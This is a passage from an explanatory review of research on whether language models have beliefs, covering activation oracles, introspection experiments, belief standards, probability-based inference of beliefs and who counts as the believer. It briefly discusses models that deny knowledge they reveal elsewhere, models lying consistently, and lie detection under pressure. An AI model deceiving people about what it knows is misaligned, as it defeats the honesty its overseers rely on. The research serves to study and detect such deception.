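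Oracles sometimes reveal things that prompting doesn't, as the secret words show. The evidence that they improve on plain probes is weaker. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on specific tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat a linear probe. However, oracles let you ask questions for which nobody has labels. An ordinary probe needs those labels, so you can't train one for a secret word if you have no idea what the word might be.

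### Descriptions without questions

The natural language autoencoders from the section on reasoning don't need a question either, since they learn by describing an activation well enough for a second model to reconstruct it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 continue a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which any reader could guess from the carrot in the poem. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model replaced "rabbit" about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affects what the model writes.

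Most claims in these descriptions are still unreliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four published autoencoders. Another model could use the descriptions to answer classification questions about the original text with 79–86% accuracy, but the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the individual claims. In the researchers' own training runs, this problem got worse as the reconstructions got better, because a false detail can still help to reconstruct an activation. Some unsupported claims could be true of the model's internal state, which can't be checked against the text, but many are inventions, such as wrong names for a person in the text.

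One practical test of such tools is whether they help predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a predictor the transcript of a conversation and asks whether a change to it would alter the model's behavior. The predictor can also query an activation oracle, an autoencoder's descriptions or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), research of this kind has found that activation tools add nothing to what the written reasoning reveals.

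### Ask the model about itself

It would be simpler if a model could report on its own activations, but such reports are hard to check because models are trained on many human accounts of introspection and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addressed this by adding something known to the activations and checking the model's report against it.

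Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

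To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it might infer the injection from having written about bread. Lindsey also checked that the vectors didn't make the model answer yes to questions in general, by injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were much stronger.

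In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

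### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the injection experiment can't distinguish "someone altered my activations" from "something here is unusual", because both are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but included statements like "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt.

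Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts and raising few false alarms on normal trials. But they also reported injected thoughts in many trials where only the prompt was odd. They still couldn't distinguish these trials from those with real injections when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text.

Lindsey's model also had to name the concept, and a general sense that something was odd wouldn't be enough for that. But the injected vector makes the model more likely to produce the word, so a model that noticed something odd and then said the most likely word could pass without observing its own state. Other researchers, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that models could detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. The critics couldn't test the Claude models, so their results show a possible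 alternative explanation but don't establish that it is right for Claude.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also used a target closer to belief. A model reads a text that contradicts something it knows, such as one saying that Rome is the capital of France. A score computed from the model's activations measures how strongly each answer, Paris or Rome, prevails across the layers. The researchers sorted these scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from 30 examples. They took success as a sign that a model can introspect on its beliefs.

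Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe to make the same predictions from only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", the numbers the model looks up for each word before any layer runs. The probe had no access to the misleading text, so it couldn't have detected a conflict.

| Accuracy at predicting the strength of | Llama 3 70B, itself | Llama 3 70B, word probe | Gemma 3 27B, itself | Gemma 3 27B, word probe |
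|---|---|---|---|---|
| The known answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| The contradicting answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The probe matched or beat the models' apparent self-knowledge on every measure. It probably used a simple cue, such as how common the names are, since models tend to retain facts about well-known things. The probe had several hundred labeled examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models used the same shortcut, but it does mean that their success isn't evidence of introspection.

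Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could using no more computation. They had models judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens, and found that models can appear to introspect without meeting this standard.

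Lindsey's result passes one test that the belief experiment fails. The injected vector isn't in the text, so nobody could detect it by reading the prompt. Whether the result passes the stricter standard depends on what the outsider can see. Someone with the activations and the list of concept vectors could probably use a linear probe to find the injected vector in far more than 20% of trials.

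## What would make an internal state a belief?

Under the working definition, a belief is whatever internal state makes a model treat a claim as true across tasks. This definition combines an internal state with a pattern of behavior, two things that philosophers often separate.

Suppose you tell a model that you're allergic to peanuts, and ten messages later it recommends a dessert without nuts. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses a similar case to contrast two views of belief. On the interpretationist view, the model believes you have an allergy if attributing that belief to it helps predict its behavior. On the representational view, the model also needs an internal state that carries the information about your allergy and helps produce the recommendation. A representationalist might therefore find that a model has no beliefs even if all its answers are sensible, whereas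 an interpretationist could attribute beliefs to it without using probes.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that even thermostats have beliefs, in the minimal sense of having states that carry information and are separate from any desire. They then tested language models for other properties of belief, such as logical consistency. For example, a model that labels "A viper is a vertebrate" true should also label "A viper has a brain" true. Their models, with about 100 million parameters, gave consistent answers to reworded questions less than 70% of the time. Editing a model to change one answer often changed unrelated answers too. The researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

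### Four standards for an internal state

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on negated statements. They later proposed four standards for what such probes should detect, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), and they expect a real model to meet each standard only to some degree.

**Accuracy** means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. If a probe's readings suggested that a model believes Lyon is the capital of France, along with many similar errors, they couldn't help explain why the model is good at geography. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. You would start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it's raining, not about monetary policy.

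**Coherence** means the readings are consistent with each other. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its negation should get opposite readings, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". You can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident of both "even" and "odd".

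**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the state works for every topic. If true statements lay in one direction for cities and the opposite direction for plants, you would need a separate method for each topic, and you couldn't read beliefs about topics for which you had none. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A state that looks disorderly when read with a linear probe may look uniform when read with a better tool.

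**Use** means that the model relies on the state in producing its output. For example, a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain picks the umbrella. If pushing its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes it switch to the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from the information that Canberra is Australia's capital, but they would give different answers when asked about it.

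A probe can meet one standard and fail another. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on plain statements but incoherent on statements containing "not". On simple facts, CCS gave coherent readings for a statement and its negation but was barely more accurate than guessing. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found did well on uniformity, since it worked for every kind of statement they tried. However, steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, so there is little evidence that the model uses it.

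Some skeptics think no state could meet these standards, because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, and humans keep track of what is true, at least in some areas, because doing so helps them leave descendants.

A harder problem is that a state might meet all four standards without being a belief. One example is a representation of what well-informed people would say. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and available for every subject, and a model trained on human writing would have many uses for it. The standards would help to rule it out only where what those people would say differs from what is true.

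Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a related objection. People sometimes act on a claim without believing it, as when a lawyer treats a client as innocent for the length of a trial. Philosophers call this acceptance. Like belief, acceptance can guide output, work across subjects and be fairly coherent, so probes may not distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede would look at behavior instead. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake, so you can vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes.

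### Is there enough behavior to go on?

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that a model's behavior is weak evidence of what it believes. If someone keeps investing in the stock market, you can infer that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model only produces text, and asking it for its beliefs isn't a good substitute for observing such actions, because it can give the answers it was trained to give without using any internal record.

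Economists can make people's reports more honest by paying them for accuracy. Suppose you announce a probability x for an event, and I pay you 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If you think the chance is 70%, you expect to earn 79 cents on average by announcing 70%, but only 75 cents by announcing 90%. Your expected payment is highest when you announce the probability you believe. But as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it.

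Their other argument is that everything in a prompt, and everything left out of it, can affect the answer. A prompt such as "Forget the game and tell me what you really think" is more text for the model to respond to, so no wording can free the answer from the influence of context. The same problem affects experiments on people, who may draw conclusions from how the experimenter phrases a question.

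### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how much a model's behavior can show about its beliefs. They asked nine models three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a hidden-role game is the werewolf, and what the result of an experiment will be. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked the question about each case in 16 ways.

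Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for decisions. One simply asks whether to screen the patient, for example, and the rest are variations on three themes:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
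- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy one.

The three versions are the same decision for someone who only wants the best average result. At a belief of 25%, the bet gains 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. At 12%, it loses 0.4 points. In all three versions, the bet is worth taking only if the belief is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33%.

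Here is how a perfectly consistent model would decide about four invented patients:

| Belief that the patient is sick | 5% cut-off | 10% cut-off | 20% cut-off | 33% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | no | no | no | no |
| 12% | yes | yes | no | no |
| 25% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 40% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If you see only that the model screens a patient at a 10% cut-off but not at a 20% cut-off, you can infer that it puts the probability of disease between 10% and 20%. You can then predict that it will take a 9-to-1 bet on the disease and turn down a 4-to-1 bet. If it had screened the patient at 33% but not at 10%, no belief would fit both choices.

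Real models are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder predict the probability of a yes. Write L(x) for log(x / (1 − x)), the log odds of x. Then

L(probability of yes) = β × [L(z) − L(t)]

where z is the belief about this case, t is the cut-off the model actually applies, and β measures how sharply its choices depend on its belief. With t at 20% and β at 3, the model says yes 70% of the time when z is 25%, and 14% of the time when z is 12%. With β at 1, the figures are 57% and 35%, so the belief tells you much less about the decision.

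The researchers fitted β and t for each decision prompt on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the probability reports and predicted the decisions, or did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where 50% would be chance, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number per case didn't improve the predictions.

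A single number might predict answers well only because the method was fitted to many examples of each prompt. So the researchers also fitted the method to two of the three themes in two of the areas, then predicted answers for the third theme in the third area. For the most capable models, these predictions were still highly accurate.

You also don't need all 16 prompts. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance that the other answers gave together. This is compatible with the finding that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, because that finding is about a model's confidence in its own answers, not the chance that a patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder also measure whether the stated probability predicts the model's decisions, which it can do even if it is badly wrong about the patient.

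Weaker models often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their decisions across wordings still varied with the same number, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have degrees of belief, but may not apply them consistently as probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in their results, came closest to the cut-offs in its instructions.

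### What the sixteen answers leave open

These results weaken the claim that text is too limited to reveal a belief, because sixteen short prompts were enough to predict a capable model's decisions in situations that were new to the method. The results also provide some of the evidence that Friedman and Duede ask for, since one number still predicts the model's choices when the bets and costs vary the stakes, although those stakes were only points in a prompt.

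The argument about context holds up better. All 16 prompts call for a sensible judgment, and none gives the model a reason to mislead anyone. If a model told the same lie in all of them, an interpretationist would credit it with the belief it was pretending to have. The interpretationist would also need to look at other kinds of behavior, such as the French translations in which Cooney and colleagues' gender models revealed what they denied knowing.

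Probe readings also depend on the context, and Lampinen and colleagues found cases where they reversed. With either method, you can vary the context and look for what stays the same.

A representationalist can also accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results and still ask what produced them. Each prompt told the model to reason before answering, so the model may have worked out a new estimate from the patient's age and medical history all 16 times. It could then behave consistently without having a stored judgment that the patient is probably ill.

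Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test of whether a model's stated belief includes all the information it acts on. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 20% chance of disease but recommends screening only one group. If that group turns out to have the disease more often, the model's recommendations reflected information that its stated probability left out. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this test using the number they had inferred from all the answers, and found that it left out little for highly capable models.

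But consistent decisions don't guarantee consistent probabilities. If a model gives a 30% chance of a positive test, an 80% chance of disease after a positive result and a 10% chance after a negative one, it should put the overall chance of disease at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this kind of rule, including some whose decisions were consistent with their stated beliefs. People break the rules of probability too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds little exact coherence in models, and argues for measuring how far they depart from it instead of denying that they have beliefs.

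Agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, provide richer evidence than Levinstein and Herrmann had in mind in 2023. If you ask an agent to book your trip to the Australian parliament, and it says the parliament is in Canberra but books a flight to Sydney, you can compare what it said with what it did, as you would with a person. The booking is still text that the model produced in response to a context, so the problem of context remains. But false beliefs can make a task fail, so the agent has some reason to act on accurate ones. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions and leave open whether their method works for longer tasks.

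### The same answer with different evidence behind it

All of these tests measure what a model thinks now. A belief also affects how you respond to new evidence. If a coin has landed heads once in two tosses, you might put the chance of heads at 50%. If it has landed heads 20 times in 40, you would say the same, but another head should move you much less. Someone who starts with no idea about the coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

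(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One more head takes the first estimate from 50% to 60% and the second from 50% to about 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use coins to separate the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. They gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a written record of tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. They then fitted

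new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = number of new tosses × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. The weight is 16 × a/S = 64, which is the actual number of old tosses. A model with an a of 0.5 and an S of 0.4 has a weight of only 20, so the old evidence counts for 20 tosses instead of 64.

A record and a summary of the same 64 coin tosses contain the same evidence about the coin. Li and colleagues chose cases in which both led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth model, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and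 as 9 to 151 when given as a summary, and larger models came no closer to 64.

The weight Llama 3.1 8B gave to a source's claim about the coin also depended on the question. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, it ignored new tosses that followed the claim. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it gave the same claim as much weight as 54 observations.

Li and colleagues suggest that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and re-estimate the weight of that evidence from the text each time. Steering results from two of the models fit this explanation. When the researchers pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B toward those produced by a record of coin tosses with more heads, the predictions changed as expected. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with over 40% when a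 real record had caused the change. An unrelated passage of the same length didn't remove the steered change. But Qwen3.8-27B kept a steered change about as well as a real one, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

Successful steering is the usual evidence that a model uses an internal state, but these cases suggest that steering can change an answer without creating anything as stable as a belief. Appending contrary evidence after steering would be a better test. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, and none of their four standards can be used to tell a record from a summary.

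When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The same 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. This may help explain why Smolin and Wilder found such consistent behavior in models that reasoned before every answer.

The two studies can both be right. One number per case can predict a model's current answers, but predicting how the model would revise them may require a second number. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second number, but none of their 16 prompts introduced new evidence. A truth probe's score also doesn't measure how easily a belief would change, since two claims could get the same score and need very different amounts of evidence to overturn. It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary facts, because Li and colleagues studied only beliefs about coins that the model formed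 from the prompt. A belief in a fact that appeared thousands of times in training might be much more stable.

### Who holds the belief?

When we say that a model believes something, it isn't obvious what "the model" refers to. A single set of weights can run millions of conversations, some of which contradict one another. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for the believer.

The simplest view is that the trained model holds the beliefs. This explains why separate conversations agree that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But the weights don't change when a user mentions an allergy, and the same weights can produce a careful doctor's answers in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist's in another. It would be hard to describe all of that behavior with one set of beliefs.

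A machine is a worse candidate, because one chip can process many conversations at once, and successive parts of one conversation can run in different cities. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider the model as it runs in a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing but the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on the 100 earlier positions through 64,000 links.

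To compare these two candidates, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers within a case came from which reasoning the model had followed. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well. So conversations with the same model have much in common, but beliefs specific to one conversation can also develop.

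The last candidate is a persona, by which Beckmann and Butlin mean a stable character with its own values and beliefs, such as the helpful assistant. They don't count every part a model can play, so they don't think a model playing Darwin has a Darwin persona. On one version of this view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to a character who claims to be conscious contains two believers, one after the other. On another version, a persona is the same believer wherever it appears.

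Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists by replaying a conversation in which the persona drifts to Qwen3 32B. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then moved the stored activations at its earlier replies about 15% toward the assistant persona, without changing the text, and the model called itself a language model all ten times. The persona therefore depends partly on activations from earlier replies, not only on the words. A critic could still say that this is a change of personality in one individual. Phineas Gage's character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain, but most people would say he was still the same person. Beckmann and Butlin consider that position coherent and don't claim to have settled the question.

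Each candidate calls for a different way of measuring:

| Believer | What counts as its belief | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | What stays the same across conversations | Ask in many new conversations, and train probes on varied contexts |
| One conversation | What the text so far has led to | Ask or probe at that point, and repeat from copies of the same conversation |
| A persona | What holds whenever that character is speaking | Ask in character in several conversations, and probe the character's replies |

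In the conversation where Lampinen and colleagues' model praised chakras, the meaning of the probe's reversed reading depends on what counts as the believer. If the believer is the trained model, the reversal is a local effect and doesn't show what the model believes. If it is the conversation, a belief may have changed. If it is a persona, the probe may have picked up a different persona's belief.

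The choice of believer also affects lie detection. The MASK benchmark compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, which makes sense if the believer is the trained model. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the benchmark compares one believer's statement with another's belief. You could instead copy the conversation just before the suspicious answer and ask the neutral question there, but the copy would still contain whatever gave the model a reason to lie.
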